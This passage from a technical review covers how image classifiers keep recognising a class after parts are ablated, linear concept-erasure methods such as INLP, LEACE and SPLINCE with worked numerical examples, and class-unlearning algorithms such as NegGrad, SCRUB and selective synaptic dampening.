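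Removing whole groups gave a very different result. The table shows accuracy losses in points. The shuffled changes in the last column also preserve how the changes to different blocks line up.

| Blocks removed from MambaVision-T | Sum of the six separate losses | Loss when removed together | Loss from shuffled changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

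Shuffled changes also did more damage together than separately. This is unsurprising, because the classifier's answer switches only when another class outscores the correct one, and two changes that are each too small to cause this may do so together. But the damage from the real ablations compounded much more, with a difference of 12.8 points for the attention blocks. The two larger models showed the same pattern, and their joint losses were up to 8.4 times the sum of the separate ones.

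This is strong evidence that groups of blocks share work that ablating one block at a time does not reveal. It does not show how they share it, because the blocks run one after another and the cause could be duplicate information, different cues or a response by the later blocks. Kousar and Zia also measured accuracy over all 1,000 classes, so their results do not show how redundant the network is for any single breed.

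Testing pairs would have missed most of the effect. Only nine of the 66 possible pairs caused significantly more damage when removed together than separately, and both blocks in each of these pairs were of the same kind. Kousar and Zia repeated the four strongest cases with aligned shuffled changes, and only one pair still showed significantly more damage from the real ablation. An engineer therefore cannot rely on testing pairs to find the important combinations. Testing every combination is feasible for twelve blocks, which have 4,095 combinations, but not for a layer of 512 channels.

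Attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, can also be ranked by random sampling. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied video transformers with 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they removed a random quarter of the heads and trained a new linear classifier on the resulting features. They scored each head by the average accuracy loss in the trials that removed it. In one model, V-JEPA, removing the top-ranked quarter lowered accuracy on a ten-class action task by 34.3 points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9 points.

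The ranking still missed some effects of removing heads together. Removing a set of heads that attend mostly to nearby positions did more damage than removing an equally large set of the highest-ranked heads. The researchers also kept only the lower-ranked half of the heads and retrained the layers that process their outputs, without using class labels. This partly restored accuracy, so the remaining heads still carried useful information that those layers had not been using well. Because the recovery required further training, it does not show a network compensating on its own.

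### Repair or counterweights

Kousar and Zia compare the compensation among MambaVision's blocks to "self-repair" in language models, where later components partly restore the output after a researcher removes an earlier one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of this apparent repair comes from counterweights, which are components that were already opposing the removed signal and now have less to oppose. The later unit in the example above is a counterweight because it subtracts half of the detector's output.

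Removing the detector's output gradually can distinguish a counterweight from a spare part, which removing it all at once cannot do. If the output falls from 8 to 4 to 0, the counterweight's contribution rises steadily from −4 to −2 to 0. A spare part would contribute nothing until the output fell below some level, and would then switch on.

Ahmad and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four language models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. The group varied these neurons' signal λ from its normal value (λ = 1), through neutral (λ = 0), to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each of 81 later components:

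contribution = a + γλ

A negative slope γ means the component opposes the signal. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 components, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted contributions at the levels in between fairly well.

Removing a concept requires removing any spare detector too, because it provides a second route to the answer. A counterweight can be left in place. In the example, switching off the later unit along with the detector would leave the score at 5, so the extra ablation would achieve nothing. It is unclear whether spare detectors or counterweights are more common in image classifiers. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single language task and chose components whose output was visibly related to words for truth and falsehood, and Kousar and Zia removed blocks completely rather than gradually.

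### Cues that spread before the edit

Recognition can also survive because the ablation comes too late. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied visual cues that classifiers use as shortcuts, such as a water background behind a seabird. They made a second version, without the cue, of each picture in two collections of composites, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class.

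They then ran both versions through a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. At one layer at a time, they took the network's internal values at the cue's location in the original picture and replaced them with the values from the version without the cue. The later layers then ran as usual. The measure of success was

share of the effect undone = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

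If a water background raises the score for "waterbird" from 5 to 8, and replacement lowers it to 5.3, the replacement has undone 90% of the effect. If replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, it has undone 10%.

In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, replacement stopped working at some layer and remained ineffective for several layers in a row. This typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the cue's influence had already begun to spread to other locations by then. The classifiers therefore kept using a cue after Wang and Lu had removed it from its original location inside the network, but not after they had removed it from the picture itself.

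These results show that the edit missed information that had moved elsewhere, not that the networks had spare detectors for the cue. Switching off a channel is a broader edit because it acts at every location, but earlier layers may already have passed the information to other channels. Editing an early layer can remove a cue before it spreads, but early layers serve many classes, so the edit could harm recognition of the others. Ranadive and colleagues found that class-selective channels matter most near the end of the network, where a cue may already have spread.

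### Suppressing single sparse-autoencoder features

A single channel often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes it a poor target for removal. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes a list x of a layer's values and computes a much longer list

z = max(0, Wx + b)

in which training pushes most entries to zero. It then reconstructs x by multiplying each entry of z by a learned direction and adding the results. Each direction with its entry is a sparse feature. Researchers name a sparse feature by looking at the picture regions where its entry is highest, and remove it by setting that entry to zero before the reconstruction.

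In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied this method to a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage has 768 values at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder turned each set into 8,192 sparse features. Sharma chose eight features that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cockpits, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. The table gives averages over the eight features.

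| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the sparse feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove it only at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |

Sharma suggests that recognition survives because the classifier spreads its evidence over many sparse features and positions. This is plausible, but a weak ablation would produce the same result. Removing a sparse feature at one position can have little effect because the classifier averages all 49 positions before its final layer. Blurring removes everything visible in the region, not just one of 8,192 sparse features. It reduced the correct class's lead over its closest rival by an average of 4.9, yet changed only 22% of answers. Removing a sparse feature everywhere reduced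 the lead by 0.11, which would be unlikely to change many answers, so the lack of changed answers is also weak evidence. Removing related sparse features together would test redundancy better, and Sharma proposes this as future work.

Reducing a single sparse feature can change a classifier's answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, and the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This hand-picked example does not show how often such edits work, but it does show that the effect need not be as negligible as Sharma's.

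A sparse feature may also be an unreliable target. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Li matched their features by direction, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and autoencoder size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. A failed removal may therefore reflect one autoencoder's training as much as it reflects the classifier.

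The choice of which parts to remove also changed the results in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models that answer questions about pictures. The pictures showed objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When the researchers selected attention heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, removing those heads changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. Removal changed 1.8% to 40.6% of those answers when they instead selected heads by comparing two pictures under the same question. At least some of the apparent robustness therefore came from removing the wrong heads, rather than from redundant routes for recognising colour.

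### The cost of closing every route

If recognition survives because the network has several routes to the answer, removing them all can also harm similar classes, which often use the same routes. Suppose that on photographs of a Tibetan terrier, detectors for coat, muzzle and build each add 5 to that breed's score, while its closest rival scores 4. On photographs of a Lhasa Apso, the same detectors add 2, 1 and 1 to that breed's lead over the Shih Tzu, and other evidence subtracts 0.5. The table shows each breed's lead over its closest rival on its own photographs, assuming that the edits do not affect the score of the terrier's rival.

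| Detectors removed | Tibetan terrier's lead | Lhasa Apso's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3.5 |
| Coat | 6 | 1.5 |
| Coat and muzzle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coat, muzzle and build | −4 | −0.5 |

The network stops recognising the Tibetan terrier only at the last step, which also makes it mistake the Lhasa Apso for a Shih Tzu. Accuracy on both breeds stays at 100% until then, but the correct breed's lead in score shrinks earlier. Someone who removes parts one after another should therefore track the scores of neighbour classes as well as their accuracy.

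A channel's low output can also help the network recognize a similar class. *What is Missing?* (2026) found that in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, channels that were important for a class and responded to its visual patterns often became less active when patterns from closely related classes were present. A channel that responds to Tibetan terriers might therefore have an unusually low output on a Lhasa Apso, which the head could use as evidence for that breed. Switching the channel off would give every picture the same low value, which could lead the network to label other dogs as Lhasa Apsos. Each additional channel removed to suppress the Tibetan terrier may take away another cue for telling similar classes apart.

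## Mathematical results on erasing directions

Erasing a direction (a weighted combination of channels) can in principle be more selective than switching off whole channels, because it leaves the other combinations intact.

A concept often lies along such a direction because each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so it can use a concept spread over many channels as easily as one confined to a single channel. Suppose long-coated dogs average 1.6 higher than short-coated dogs on one channel and 0.8 higher on another. The concept "long coat" then lies along the direction (1.6, 0.8). Switching off the first channel leaves the difference of 0.8 in the second, and switching off both also removes any other information they carried.

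### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the features x. It then subtracts the component of each picture's features that lies along the classifier's weights, an operation called orthogonal projection. The edited features lie in the classifier's nullspace, so its weighted sum is zero for every picture. But a newly trained classifier can often still predict the concept, because several directions may each carry part of it. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the edited features, removes its direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than chance.

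INLP can remove far more than the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

A single well-chosen projection may be enough to hide a concept from linear classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the difference between the two class means in word representations. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, but the researchers doubt that it removed subtler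 forms of bias, because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

### The zero-covariance theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved why the class means matter. Let the label Z be 1 for long-coated dogs and 0 for the rest. The covariance of a feature Xᵢ with the label measures whether the two tend to rise together:

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (mean of Xᵢ for long-coated dogs − overall mean of Xᵢ)

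It is zero for every feature exactly when the two classes have the same mean features. By the theorem, the means are equal exactly when no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, which gives the same probabilities for every picture. The theorem holds for losses that are convex in the classifier's scores, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which for a linear classifier is the score on the class's average features. Replacing every picture's features with its class mean therefore cannot raise the loss. If the class means are equal, the classifier then gives every picture the same score and does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers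 the cross-entropy loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant.

Let c be the list of covariances between the features and the label. An edit that replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, changes these covariances to Pc. By the theorem, the edit hides the concept from linear classifiers exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the projection that removes the mean-difference direction. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that moves the features the least in mean squared distance.

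For a concept with two classes, the general formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · c)] c, with w = Σ⁻¹c

where μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix over all pictures. The vector w contains the weights of the best least-squares predictor of the label. LEACE computes this predictor's output for a picture and subtracts a matching multiple of c. It therefore detects the concept along one direction and subtracts along another, whereas an orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both.

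### A worked example

Suppose half the pictures show long-coated dogs, and the two class means differ by (1.6, 0.8), as before. Over all pictures, the first feature has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The matrix Σ then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

With balanced classes, c is a quarter of the mean difference, or (0.4, 0.2). The predictor's weights are w = Σ⁻¹c = (0.2, 0), so it ignores the second feature. That feature does differ between the classes, but only by as much as its correlation with the first feature would lead one to expect. Since w · c = 0.08, LEACE subtracts

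(0.2 / 0.08) × (0.4, 0.2) × (x₁ − μ₁) = (1, 0.5) × (x₁ − μ₁)

The class difference falls from (1.6, 0.8) to (1.6 − 1.6, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0, 0). The mean squared distortion is (1² + 0.5²) × 2 = 2.5.

An orthogonal projection along the mean difference removes the unit direction (2, 1)/√5. Its distortion is the variance along that direction, (4 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 1)/5 = 2.6, slightly more than LEACE's. INLP does much worse. If its first classifier is fitted by least squares, it uses only the first feature, so the first round deletes that feature and leaves a mean difference of 0.8 in the second. The next round deletes the second feature as well, leaving no information about the input.

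The second concept is drooping ears. Half the dogs have them, and they are more common among the long-coated dogs. The mean difference between drooping and upright ears is (1, 1). In the table, the features are measured from their means, and t stands for x₂ − 0.5x₁.

| | Before | INLP | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (−0.4t, 0.8t) | (0, t) |
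| Difference between coats | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Difference between ears | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Mean squared distortion | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Before the edit, the best linear predictor of ear shape uses only the second feature, where the two ear types differ by 1. If the network keeps this predictor, the difference falls to 0.5 after LEACE and to 0.4 after orthogonal projection, even though ear shape was not the target.

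### Damage that no linear edit can avoid

If the head learned new weights for ear shape after either edit, the two edits would be equally good, because both leave only multiples of t. The difference between ear types would be 0.71 standard deviations, down from 1 before the edit.

No other linear edit that hides coat length could do better. Any new linear classifier on the edited features is equivalent to one on the original features whose weights v satisfy v · c = 0. The edit rules out every other set of weights, and the best one for ear shape may be among them. If e is the mean difference for ear shape, the share of its squared separation lost is

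(w · e)² / [(w · c)(e · Σ⁻¹e)]

This is 0.04 / (0.08 × 1), or one half. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the two concepts' directions, after rescaling the features to have equal variance in every direction. Erasing a concept has no effect on another concept at right angles to it, but also erases any concept with the same direction. The directions for Tibetan terrier and Lhasa Apso are probably somewhere in between.

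Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this damage by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording the relative fall in how well a probe predicts another. In the example, their measure would be 0.5 with a least-squares probe. They then train a transformation of the features that separates the unwanted concept from the task before erasing that concept. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21.89 points, while a similar amount of the unwanted concept remained detectable. The limit above applies to linear edits of a fixed set of features, so this result does not contradict it. An invertible linear transformation would leave the loss unchanged, so theirs must have done something else, such as discarding information or transforming the features nonlinearly.

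### Preserving a second concept

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement to LEACE. Its method, SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), makes the covariance with the unwanted concept zero, as LEACE does, and keeps the covariance with a chosen second label unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the least distortion.

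In the example, the only edit that meets both conditions replaces the features with (2t, 2t). The difference between ear types stays at (1, 1), which restores the existing predictor's full signal. But the variance of the second feature doubles from 1 to 2, so the separation is still only 0.71 standard deviations. The distortion is 5, twice that of LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two projections remove the same directions, refitting the head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives the same predictions for both. SPLINCE can therefore help when the head stays frozen or is refitted with a penalty. In the language model Llama 2 7B, the group tried to erase gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". A measure of the model's reliance on factual gender started at 15.7 and was 12.1 after LEACE, 5.9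 after an orthogonal projection and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore also distorted this reliance, raising it by about half. The group notes that SPLINCE can change the features a great deal and sometimes fails in middle layers.

SPLINCE cannot preserve every retained class when the target is itself a class. Each picture has exactly one label, so any feature's covariances with the 1,000 ImageNet labels sum to zero. Keeping the other 999 covariances fixed would also fix the target's, which erasure requires to be zero. Someone removing the Tibetan terrier would have to choose which classes to protect, and the neighbour classes would be an obvious choice.

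### Nonlinear readouts and later layers

Two classes can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose that after an edit, one feature is 3 or −3 equally often for long-coated dogs and always 0 for short-coated ones. Both classes average 0, so the theorem's condition holds, but a classifier that uses the feature's absolute value would separate them perfectly. Even labeling a dog long-coated whenever the feature is above 1.5 would be right for 75% of a balanced set. The theorem allows this because it concerns convex losses, not accuracy.

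Later layers can make such hidden information linear again. Many networks follow a weighted sum with the function max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero. Two channels that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to the absolute value of x, so a linear probe on the next layer would detect the concept that LEACE had hidden. Erasing from the features just before the head avoids this within the original network, but a nonlinear classifier trained on those features could still recover the concept.

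Belrose and colleagues address the problem of later layers by editing every layer in order, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, and pass the edited values to the next layer before fitting LEACE there. Fitting all the edits to the original network at once could fail, because each edit changes the inputs to the layers after it. They tested the procedure by removing part-of-speech information from language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the increase was not simply due to editing every layer.

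Hiding a concept from linear classifiers also does not guarantee that a head will treat the groups alike. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how much more often a profession classifier was right for one gender than for the other. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158.

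A stronger goal is to make the classes' whole distributions match as well as their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, attempt this with a method called LEOPARD. It searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises

(average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

The similarity of two feature vectors is exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. With unlimited data, the total is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example with values of 3, −3 and 0, the total would be positive, so LEOPARD would detect the difference that LEACE misses. Matching the means exactly is harder for LEOPARD, so one version applies a form of LEACE first.

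The user decides how many dimensions LEOPARD keeps. Keeping fewer makes the concept easier to hide but loses more of the other information. The search is also not guaranteed to reach zero. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on text, including biographies and tweets, so how much it would damage image features is unclear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

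### Erasure in vision models

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on text. Holstege and colleagues ran an image experiment on 10,000 photographs of faces in which smiling and wearing glasses usually went together. They erased smiling from the raw pixels and tried to preserve glasses. SPLINCE tended to lighten the area around the eyes of people without glasses and darken it for people with glasses, so a linear classifier could still detect the glasses. The test mainly illustrates how the method works, since raw pixels are very different from the features of a trained network.

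Canizales and colleagues, who used erasure to explain classifiers' answers in their work on alternative cues, applied LEACE and two other procedures to the internal features of image classifiers. They obtained each concept's direction from captions using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space.

The clearest measurement of how erasing one concept affects others comes from a much simpler model. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first of these numbers, and about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough. They then removed the red component from the compressed colours by orthogonal projection.

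In the chosen network, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.28. A network that always output medium grey would have an error of 0.25 on red. The errors for lime and purple stayed at zero. Across all colours, the damage closely followed the squared similarity to red, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A colour with a similarity of 0.5 to red would be damaged about a quarter as much as red. The geometry predicts this, because the length of the removed component equals the similarity. The fit was nearly as good across all 60 training runs, with an average R² of 0.95.

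Permanent removal was less selective. When Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights into and out of the red dimension to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for its opposite, cyan, because the network had used the same dimension for both colours. Projection should remove both positive and negative components, so the formula alone does not explain why the earlier edit spared cyan. They then trained new networks with an extra penalty that kept other colours out of the red dimension. Zeroing the weights in these networks raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged. This result is encouraging, but the method requires choosing the concept before training, and it was tested on colours, which have only three input values each.

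### The singular-value method

Kodge and colleagues' method works on an ordinary trained classifier, without such preparation. It removes target-specific directions from every convolutional and linear layer. On ImageNet, it uses one picture from each of the 999 retained classes and 500 pictures of the target class.

For each layer, the method collects the inputs produced by the retained pictures in one matrix and those produced by the target pictures in another. In a convolutional layer, each row is a patch of the input that a filter covers. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix into perpendicular directions uᵢ with singular values σᵢ. The share of the total squared activation along direction i is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ². The method gives that direction the importance

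λᵢ = αpᵢ / [(α − 1)pᵢ + 1]

When α is 1, the importance equals the share. Larger values of α move the importance closer to 1. The retained and target pictures have separate settings, αᵣ and α_f.

Let Uᵣ be the matrix whose columns are the retained pictures' directions, and Λᵣ the diagonal matrix of their importances. The method forms Pᵣ = UᵣΛᵣUᵣᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. It forms P_f from the target pictures in the same way. The part specific to the target is

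P_dis = P_f − P_f Pᵣ = P_f(I − Pᵣ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The importances are essential here. Without them, both P_f and Pᵣ would equal I, and P_dis would be zero.

The last step moves the edit into the weights. If x is a row of inputs and θ is the layer's weight matrix, the layer computes xθᵀ. Removing the target-specific part from the input gives

(x − xP_dis)θᵀ = x[θ(I − P_dis)ᵀ]ᵀ

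so replacing θ with θ(I − P_dis)ᵀ has the same effect as editing every input. Kodge and colleagues try several pairs of αᵣ and α_f and keep the one with the highest value of retain accuracy × (1 − forget accuracy), with accuracies written as fractions.

This score depends only on the classifier's answers, so the search does not check whether a new probe could still find the target. The method also lacks LEACE's guarantee because it does not force the class means to be equal.

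How well the method protects similar classes depends on how many retained classes share a direction. If a direction appears in both decompositions, the edit removes a fraction λ_f(1 − λᵣ) of it. The table uses the settings Kodge and colleagues chose for a vision transformer on ImageNet, αᵣ = 100 and α_f = 10. It assumes that each class that uses the direction has 20% of its squared activation along it, and that all pictures have the same total squared activation.

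| Classes that use the direction | Share among retained pictures | λ_f | λᵣ | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan terrier only | 0% | 0.71 | 0 | 71% |
| Tibetan terrier and five similar breeds | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.09 | 65% |
| All 118 dog breeds | 2.3% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 21% |

The method would protect a direction shared by all dogs fairly well, but it would treat a direction shared by six breeds almost as if it belonged to the Tibetan terrier alone. This may help explain the losses that Kodge and colleagues measured in similar breeds.

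They also tested what happens when the retained sample leaves out a class. When they removed cats from a CIFAR-10 classifier without using any dog pictures, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. Leaving out any other class lowered accuracy on that class by at most 1.7 points. Dogs were also the class the original network most often confused with cats. Including more pictures of the neighbour classes in the retained sample would raise λᵣ for the directions those classes use, and might reduce the damage.

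### Leaving the early layers unedited

In a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the singular-value method changed the weights of later layers more than those of earlier ones. This fits the idea that class-specific features appear late, so it might be possible to skip the early layers.

Kodge and colleagues tested this by leaving the first layer unedited, then the first two, and so on. Retain accuracy barely changed, but forget accuracy rose steadily as they left more layers unedited. Editing every layer also gave the most consistent results. The small early edits therefore contributed to the removal and did little harm to the retained classes as a whole.

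One possible reason is that the edits add up. If each edit removes only part of the target's signal, skipping some leaves more for the head to use. Stronger edits to the late layers might compensate, so the experiment does not prove that editing early layers is necessary. The method also computes all its edits from the original network's activations, a shortcut that Belrose and colleagues warn about. After the first layer changes, later layers receive different inputs from those used to compute their edits.

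### Depth-aware removal

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, set the strength of the edit separately at each depth. Their method, DAMP (depth-aware modulation by projection), divides a network into five stages. At the end of each stage, it computes the mean input to the next layer for every class. It then subtracts from the target's mean the part that some weighted combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length one, is the target-specific direction q. The method changes the next layer's weights W to

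W(I − αqqᵀ)

Since q is perpendicular to every retained class's mean, this edit does not change the layer's response to those means. Unlike the singular-value method, it protects a similar class with few pictures as much as any other class. Individual pictures vary around their class mean, so the edit can still change the layer's response to them.

The strength α depends on depth and on how well a linear probe can tell the target from the retained classes:

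α = (2 × probe accuracy − 1) × stage / 5

with negative values set to zero. A probe accuracy of 90% gives α = 0.16 at the first stage and 0.8 at the last. In tests on CIFAR-10, weaker edits left some recognition of the target and stronger ones did more damage to the retained classes.

The direction q exists only if the retained classes' means do not span the whole feature space. Many layers of a standard vision transformer have 768 inputs, so the means of 999 retained classes could span the whole space and leave no direction to remove. Something similar may have happened in one of Hatami and colleagues' tests. Their five-layer convolutional network has 128 final features, fewer than the 199 retained classes in Tiny ImageNet. Removing one class lowered its retain accuracy from 54.9% to 50.4%, the largest loss in any of their single-class tests. A ResNet-18, which has 512 final features, fell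 only from 53.4% to 52.8% on the same dataset. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks differ in other ways too.

DAMP reduced forget accuracy to zero in all the single-class tests, but Hatami and colleagues sometimes raised the edit strengths by hand. For a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, they added 3 to every strength α. If they applied the formula as written, each edit multiplied the target's component by a number between −2 and −3. This would reverse and amplify the target's signal, and a new linear probe might detect it as easily as before. Hatami and colleagues did not compare DAMP with the singular-value method, so their results do not show which removes a class more cleanly.

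## Benchmarks of class unlearning algorithms

Most class unlearning algorithms train the network further with a changed objective and let the gradients determine which weights change, rather than looking for particular channels or directions to remove. Researchers usually compare these algorithms by accuracy on the target class, accuracy on the retained classes and a privacy test. These scores can show that a removal failed, but changing one number in the classification head does about as well as the best algorithms on the two accuracy scores.

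Most of the algorithms use cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary training lowers. For a picture with the label y, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. In the formulas, θ stands for the network's weights, L_f for the average loss on target pictures and L_r for the average loss on retained ones. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and η is the step size.

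### Reversing the training on target pictures

The simplest algorithm, NegGrad (short for negative gradient), runs ordinary training backwards on pictures of the target:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f

NegGrad uses no retained pictures, so nothing in the update protects the other classes. It also has no natural end point, because the loss grows without limit as p, the probability assigned to the target class, approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the target's score has size 1 − p, so NegGrad starts slowly and speeds up as the network gets worse, whereas ordinary training slows down as it succeeds. Kodge and colleagues therefore capped the size of the gradients, ran at most 500 steps and stopped early if accuracy on the target fell below a threshold.

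NegGrad+ adds an ordinary training step on retained pictures:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f − η∇Lᵣ

In Kodge and colleagues' version, the first term is dropped once the network rarely recognises the target, and the remaining steps only restore performance on the retained classes. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed NegGrad+ in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) because earlier studies had compared new algorithms only with the weaker NegGrad.

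### Training on wrong labels

Random labelling gives each target picture a randomly chosen wrong label and then trains the model as usual. Because the labels are random, the expected loss on a new target picture is lowest when the model gives every other class the same probability, which is one ninth in CIFAR-10. By contrast, when Kodge and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network without cats, it labelled many of the cats as dogs. Random labelling can therefore match a retrained model's forget accuracy while giving the target pictures different labels.

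SalUn (saliency unlearning) limits this training to the weights that most affect the target. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute a mask with one entry per weight:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

They usually set γ to the median, so half of the weights stay fixed. The algorithm then changes the other half to minimise

(loss on target pictures with random labels) + αLᵣ

The mask does not account for whether the retained classes need the same weights. Only the second term protects those classes, and it requires retained images throughout training.

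### Moving away from the original model

Kurmanji and colleagues' own algorithm, SCRUB, compares the edited network with a frozen copy of the original. For each picture x, it measures how far apart their predictions are:

d(x) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the original and edited networks assign to class k. The value is zero when the two agree completely. SCRUB minimises

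α × (average d on retained pictures) + γLᵣ − (average d on target pictures)

SCRUB trains the edited network to copy the original on retained pictures and disagree with it on target pictures. When Kurmanji and colleagues trained only for disagreement on the target pictures, performance on the retained classes also fell. When they optimised the whole loss at once, it oscillated. SCRUB therefore alternates between passes through the target pictures and the retained ones, and finishes with several passes through the retained pictures.

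### Removing a class with fewer pictures

An owner may no longer have the training pictures, or may not be allowed to use those of the target. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) replace the target pictures with artificial noise. Their algorithm, UNSIR, adjusts the pixels of a noise image to maximise the network's loss for the label "Tibetan terrier". It then trains the network to give the noise that label, which disrupts the weights that recognise the breed. This "impair" step also harms other classes, so a "repair" step trains the network briefly on retained pictures. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, describes a variant called GKT that needs no real pictures because its repair step uses a second kind of noise, which the network classifies with as little error as possible.

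Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, involves no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure a weight's importance by the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. Let Fᵢ be the importance of weight i over all training pictures and F_f,i its importance over target pictures. The algorithm leaves the weight alone unless F_f,i > αFᵢ, in which case it applies

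θᵢ ← min(λFᵢ / F_f,i, 1) × θᵢ

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important for the target as for the training set overall keeps 2% of its value, while one that is five times as important does not change. The rule does little to protect weights that a few similar classes share. On ImageNet, a weight that matters equally to six breeds and to nothing else is about 167 times as important for each of them as for the average picture, so it would keep 0.6% of its value.

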